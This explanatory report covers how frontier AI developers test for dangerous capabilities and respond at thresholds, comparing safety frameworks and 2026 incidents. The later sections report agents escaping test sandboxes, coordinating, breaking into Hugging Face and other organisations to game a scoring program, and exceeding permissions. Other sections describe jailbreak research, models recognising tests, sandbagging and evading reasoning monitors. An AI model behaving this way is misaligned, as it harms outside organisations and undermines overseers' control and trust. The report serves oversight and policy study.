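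Suppose the model solves 20 of the 50 tasks (40%). That is below the 50% threshold, so a developer that allowed no margin for error would clear it. But the 50 programs are only a sample of the software that criminals might attack, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the true rate could be above half. To keep the whole interval below 50%, the model would have to solve no more than 18 tasks. If the developer also expects that outsiders with better tools could add ten percentage points after release, the limit falls to 13.

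The second margin is partly guesswork, because nobody knows in advance how much better outsiders will be at using the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature.

### Red-teaming

A capability evaluation measures what a model could do without its safeguards. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. They often look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safety rules that works for many different requests.

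The time AISI's red teams needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

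If a system takes an expert several hours to jailbreak, casual attackers will be deterred, but that time may shrink. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours a human expert needs are a poor measure of protection. A red team's failure to find a jailbreak also doesn't show that a larger team, or the same team with another week, would have failed.

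### Trials of human uplift

Neither kind of test shows how much a model would help a real person. A model might answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly, but a beginner might ask the wrong questions or fail to carry out the instructions. Researchers can measure the effect directly by giving some volunteers AI and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how they do, with the difference called uplift.

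*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology with dangerous uses. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no protocols. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

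The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

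Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. The trial therefore does not settle whether AI helps, but it makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these novices using these models over eight weeks. Since the researchers chose this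 analysis after seeing the data, it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

In the recorded conversations with participants, models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials in another task, which may explain why the help was limited. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

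These weaknesses may not last. About six months passed between the end of the trial and the publication of its results. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown nearly threefold over those six months. Biological skill may not improve at the same pace, but by the time results from such a slow trial are published, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested. Trials are therefore more useful for checking whether quicker tests predict how much models help people in practice than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

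In its December 2025 announcement, the UK government rated AI's abilities more highly than Hong and colleagues did. It claimed that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both could be right, since AI may help a novice with a single task without enabling them to complete a whole sequence of tasks.

### Safety cases

A developer that has run several kinds of test has to decide whether the results together justify a release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

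For the hacking model, the main claim might be that its release would not noticeably increase the number of successful break-ins. The developer could argue that the model cannot find enough flaws to matter, and support this with the evaluation. If the model can find enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop criminals from using this ability, and support that with red-teaming. AISI published a template for the first kind of argument in November 2024 and an example of the second in May 2025.

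Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find, though it does not improve the evidence. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the red team tested the filters only in English, or that the evaluation gave the model one hour per program when criminals could let it run for a week. The case also applies only to the use it describes, so an argument that relies on filters on the developer's servers would no longer hold if the developer published the weights.

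### Scores that depend on the set-up

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look safe. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that does not test dangerous abilities. It consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions, in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. On the day OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published the model's scores with two different set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score was 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with the other.

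The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
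| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the memory features than at the highest setting without them. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, so a tester who tried only one setting could have badly misjudged its abilities.

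If a dangerous capability evaluation had a threshold of 80%, the same model would have scored below it with the first harness and far above it with the second. Its developer should go by the second score if attackers could use the same features, and OpenAI's customers can use similar ones through its programming interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, described how such features had helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

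The standard harness is better for measuring progress because every model faces the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on a different harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol, but smaller than the mistaken comparison suggested.

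The time and computing power that testers allow can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A low limit makes a test cheaper, but the test may miss what a well-funded attacker could do with more computing power.

### Tests that are too easy

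A test can also fail to measure a model's ability because its tasks are too easy. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates near the top of a test's range depend on a few hard tasks. If only five tasks take people longer than 16 hours, one lucky success raises the model's score on them by 20 percentage points. If the model completes all five, the results can't show whether the longest tasks it can complete take people 20 hours or 200.

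Such a ceiling does no harm if the danger threshold is well below it, since the test can still show that a model has crossed the threshold. But suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and its test is reliable only for tasks of up to 16 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the developer will lose the ability to measure progress reliably about five months before its models reach the danger threshold. If the length doubles every 89 days, the gap is about four months.

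Harder tests are expensive to build. A developer would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, about three years for one person, to time three experts on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours. Developers therefore need to start on the next test long before models reach the limit of what the current one can measure.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a thorough test contains far fewer requests than a popular model receives. If a model fails with probability *p* on each request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is

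1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests before release, and a more than 99.99% chance of appearing in 10 million uses afterwards. The developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Pre-deployment checks can miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

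*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. An ordinary test records only whether a request produced a harmful answer. The paper instead estimates how likely the request was to produce one, even if it never did, and calls this the request's elicitation probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

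They then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous requests. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one request in *n* reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, when *n* is large,

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Once they have these, they can calculate *Q* for a much larger number of requests.

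Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a 1-in-100-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Between these two groups, requests become ten times rarer and the number of zeros in the odds halves, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 1-in-100 chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least a 1-in-10 chance. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in its test, but it should expect 100,000 user requests to include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

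When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, but a simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

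The forecast also depends on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers did. This may not hold if an attacker studies the model's refusals and invents a new approach, or if someone publishes a new jailbreak. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting failures that arise from heavy use than those caused by deliberate attacks.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to measure rare failures, which is to steer a model toward harmful behaviour until failures are common enough to count, and then correct for the steering. If the steering makes a harmful answer 10,000 times as likely, for example, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This method requires fewer samples, but somebody still has to know which kind of failure to look for.

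### Models that recognise tests

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1%. If its successor also breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks but recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, and the successor will wrongly seem ten times safer.

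AI agents can find out a lot about the environment they are tested in. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in an isolated test environment, had identified AISI by name despite the institute's initial countermeasures. The agent had also inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can work out who is testing it has the information it would need to behave differently during tests, though this finding does not show that OpenClaw would have behaved differently elsewhere.

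Models may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for capability evaluations, because a developer could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability and release it with weak safeguards. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Different tests can give conflicting results even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations that AISI reported in September, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than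 earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct, and the gap between them is not evidence that Astra recognised OpenAI's test. A developer may also have trained its newest model to avoid the failure its test was designed to detect, so a score of 0% is weak evidence about how the model behaves in other situations.

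### Checks before training and internal use

Even a perfect test just before public release can't prevent harm that occurs earlier. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period, employees can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and the model may take actions nobody asked for.

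Internal use can also reveal what earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained to work on problems for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole run. It then restored limited access.

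A model that learns by acting can cause harm during training, before anyone has tested the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and developers reward the ones that succeed, but some of the actions it tries may be harmful. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

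OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should check training tasks for faults that reward cheating, isolate models from outside systems, and keep records that nobody can alter. If monitoring detects a dangerous action, it should alert a staff member and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which they will not proceed.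 Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

By November, OpenAI had extended its checks to those uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave well. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's behaviour and on limits built into the product.

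Public bodies also addressed the earlier stages. On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent for frontier developers and how it will work with industry to develop them. Four days later, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, reports that the agencies advise developers to conduct a structured risk assessment before starting any training run, evaluation or deployment, and to proceed only when their leadership is satisfied.

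A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the model keeps changing after each test. A developer may find halfway through a run that the model cannot escape from its isolated environment, but the model could learn how to before the run ends. The developer therefore has to predict how much the model could improve before the next test, and pause for tests often enough that a wrong prediction does little harm. More frequent pauses make training slower and more expensive, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to test less often.

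## What do developers do when a model reaches a danger threshold?

When tests suggest that a model is dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, limit the release or stop work. It may have to choose while competitors release their own models. Many developers have tried to settle this choice in advance with if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards or halt if a model shows a stated capability. They publish these commitments in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI.

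### How an if-then commitment works

A complete commitment has seven parts. The rules on cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include all of them:

1. Threshold: a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
2. Test: before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It may add slower studies by experts.
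3. Alert: for each automated test, OpenAI fixes in advance a score which suggests that the model may have reached the threshold.
4. Decision-maker: a group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends what to do. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.
5. Safeguard: OpenAI must protect the model against theft, and against misuse before outsiders can use it.
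6. Review of the remaining risk: the advisory group examines how well the safeguards work. It can ask for more tests or recommend a more limited release.
7. Exception: OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

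A higher level, "Critical", applies to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In April 2025 it had not yet specified these safeguards, and it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it did so.

OpenAI applies these rules only to dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way without frontier AI. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion is close to the case for early warning, which concerns harms that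 are both sudden and irreversible, but OpenAI requires only one of the two.

### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main dangers** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
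| **Earlier warning** | No fixed alert threshold | The High level comes before Critical | Alert thresholds below each danger threshold |
| **Main promise** | Keep at least its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and publish regular risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A response plan after an alert, and a review of the safety case before general release |
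| **Final decision** | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The company's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| **Competitors** | Most stronger measures depend on what competitors do | May lower safeguards under the conditions above | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind has formal alert thresholds, which it sets below its danger thresholds, called critical capability levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical capability level, and Google DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI's High level can similarly warn that a model is approaching its Critical level, but a model at the High level is already dangerous.

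Anthropic's list does not include cyberattacks. Its earlier policy mentioned them as a capability under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that the company removed the reference in February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic therefore had no formal threshold for the danger behind one of the best-known decisions to hold back a model.

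In an assessment first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to do. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks on each from 0 to 100%. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The four groups of criteria in the table count equally towards the overall score.

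| Criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| **Overall score** | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The other seven scored between 8% and 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap comes from not adopting practices that other developers already use. Google DeepMind covered more kinds of danger than most, but lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which left it free to decide later.

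The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their practices. A developer could score well for having thresholds that are far too high, or score poorly because it never published the careful precautions it takes. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the changes of 2026. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

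### Thresholds for capability and for risk

All three companies define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. Regulators in other industries often limit the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

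Suppose a developer decides that its model may raise the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points. It estimates that ten of its users want to carry out such an attack, and that the model would raise each one's chance of success by 0.01 points. Without safeguards, the model would add about 0.1 points, ten times the limit. Filters that stop 95% of these attempts would reduce that to 0.005 points, within the limit. A capability threshold would require safeguards as soon as the model could give this help, but the threshold alone would not show how effective the filters had to be.

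The calculation depends on accurate estimates. If 100 users wanted to carry out an attack, the model would add 0.05 points, five times the limit, even with the filters, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake. This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for now.

A risk limit still has advantages. A company that sets one in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a particular risk is acceptable, and it can change its safeguards as better ones appear. But someone has to decide how much expected harm to accept in return for a model's benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to do so. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, however, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and governments left them free to define these by what a model can do.

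### What happened when models reached thresholds

In 2025, developers began to strengthen protections without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July, because neither company could rule out that its model would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and better security against theft. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had started to prepare in June, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. In both cases, the thresholds changed the conditions of access but did not stop the release.

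OpenAI took a similar precaution against hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection that the company has strengthened with each launch since. OpenAI trains models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that detect misuse, and analyses activity afterwards to find and stop attackers.

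On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new rules, but that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

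By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

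OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals, so OpenAI also relies on its classifiers and monitoring.

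One of those other layers, monitoring a model's written reasoning, has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly in tests that pushed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

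OpenAI kept only part of what it had promised in 2025. It halted only some of Astra's development. It had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not yet done so on 18 August, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definition. OpenAI could argue that the promised halt applied only to a model that had definitely reached Critical, and that it had defined the necessary safeguards by the time it concluded that Astra had.

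*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework, criticised the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague and said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. A model reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework. The High designation in February had given OpenAI about seven months' notice, but the company defined many of its stricter rules for research only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

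### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.

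The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It may resume once it believes it no longer has a significant lead, even if its safeguards are still inadequate. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

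Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Williams and Freund describe a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

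The first argument depends on how a pause would affect competitors. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a competitor's add two. If Anthropic paused and nothing else changed, the total added risk would fall from three points to two. The pause would make the world less safe only if the loss of Anthropic's research and influence raised the competitor's risk by more than one point. That could happen, but a pause might also persuade governments to act or other companies to slow down. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of these effects.

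Critics object to the broken promise as well as the reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

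The old promise was weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by the most capable governments is now only a recommendation for the industry.

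Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better to admit this. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised a public plan of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain why Anthropic believes a model's benefits justify its risks. The reports give outsiders more information, but a company that publishes a worrying report can still release the model.

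### Learning or retreat

Several leading companies have clearly moved their thresholds, and some critics claim that most have. Anthropic has revised its thresholds repeatedly, and OpenAI reorganised its own in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This evidence does not establish that most companies have relaxed their thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues conclude only that some commitments appear to have weakened without clear justification.

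Some changes have made frameworks stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. That year OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category, but it also stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of dangers for further research.

A developer can also have good reason to relax a threshold, because it has to set one before anyone has seen a model with the capability. In 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not require stronger safeguards, but should still prompt more testing. In July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated research would not apply if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic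 reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not a sign of that. The clarification makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that AI could do far more of the research without reaching the threshold.

A change to a safety rule is easier to trust if the developer makes it well before a model approaches the threshold, and bases it on new evidence about the danger rather than on the cost of the safeguard. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic's stated reason was that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it. That may be right, but a company about to be bound by a rule is badly placed to judge alone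 whether the rule should be narrowed.

### Who can overrule an alert

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, only if a major part of their case is that other developers' models are just as risky. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Without such a demand, Anthropic must obtain a review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

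The people who make these decisions are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many high-risk industries guard against such pressure with a senior risk officer and internal auditors who can challenge executives. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a comparable officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most frameworks also didn't make clear who could veto a decision.

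Some alerts are false, so someone must be able to overrule them. But the developer can decide what happens while an alert is still in dispute. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not proved that it is dangerous.

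## How were the warnings of 2026 noticed and answered?

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after early warning failed. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible. Staff had already seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July. This and other incidents that year are evidence of how quickly AI developers notice warnings and how they respond.

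### Four incidents and their delays

Where only the month is public, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Disclosure | Response | Event to notice | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | Up to 120 days | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
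| OpenAI's agents gain access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the US government | OpenAI notifies the government | 44 to 74 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI stops the evaluation on 20 July | 9 days | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
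| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | About the same day | By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training until 1 October | Less than a day or so | Up to 5 days |

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were taking a hacking test in a computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out, exchanged messages although they should have been working alone, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and some login credentials. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

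The test was part of the cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed the scoring program would demand more. Attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. The agents set off the alert of 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own network. If they had stopped after Hugging Face, that alert would not have sounded. Hugging Face might still have traced them, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating.

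The case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, included a further delay of 10 to 40 days between OpenAI learning of the access and telling the government. In Anthropic's case, Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in some of the year's incidents a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

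In July, government testers at AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour, recording 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). At that rate, anyone who carries out 35 independent runs and reads the records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action.

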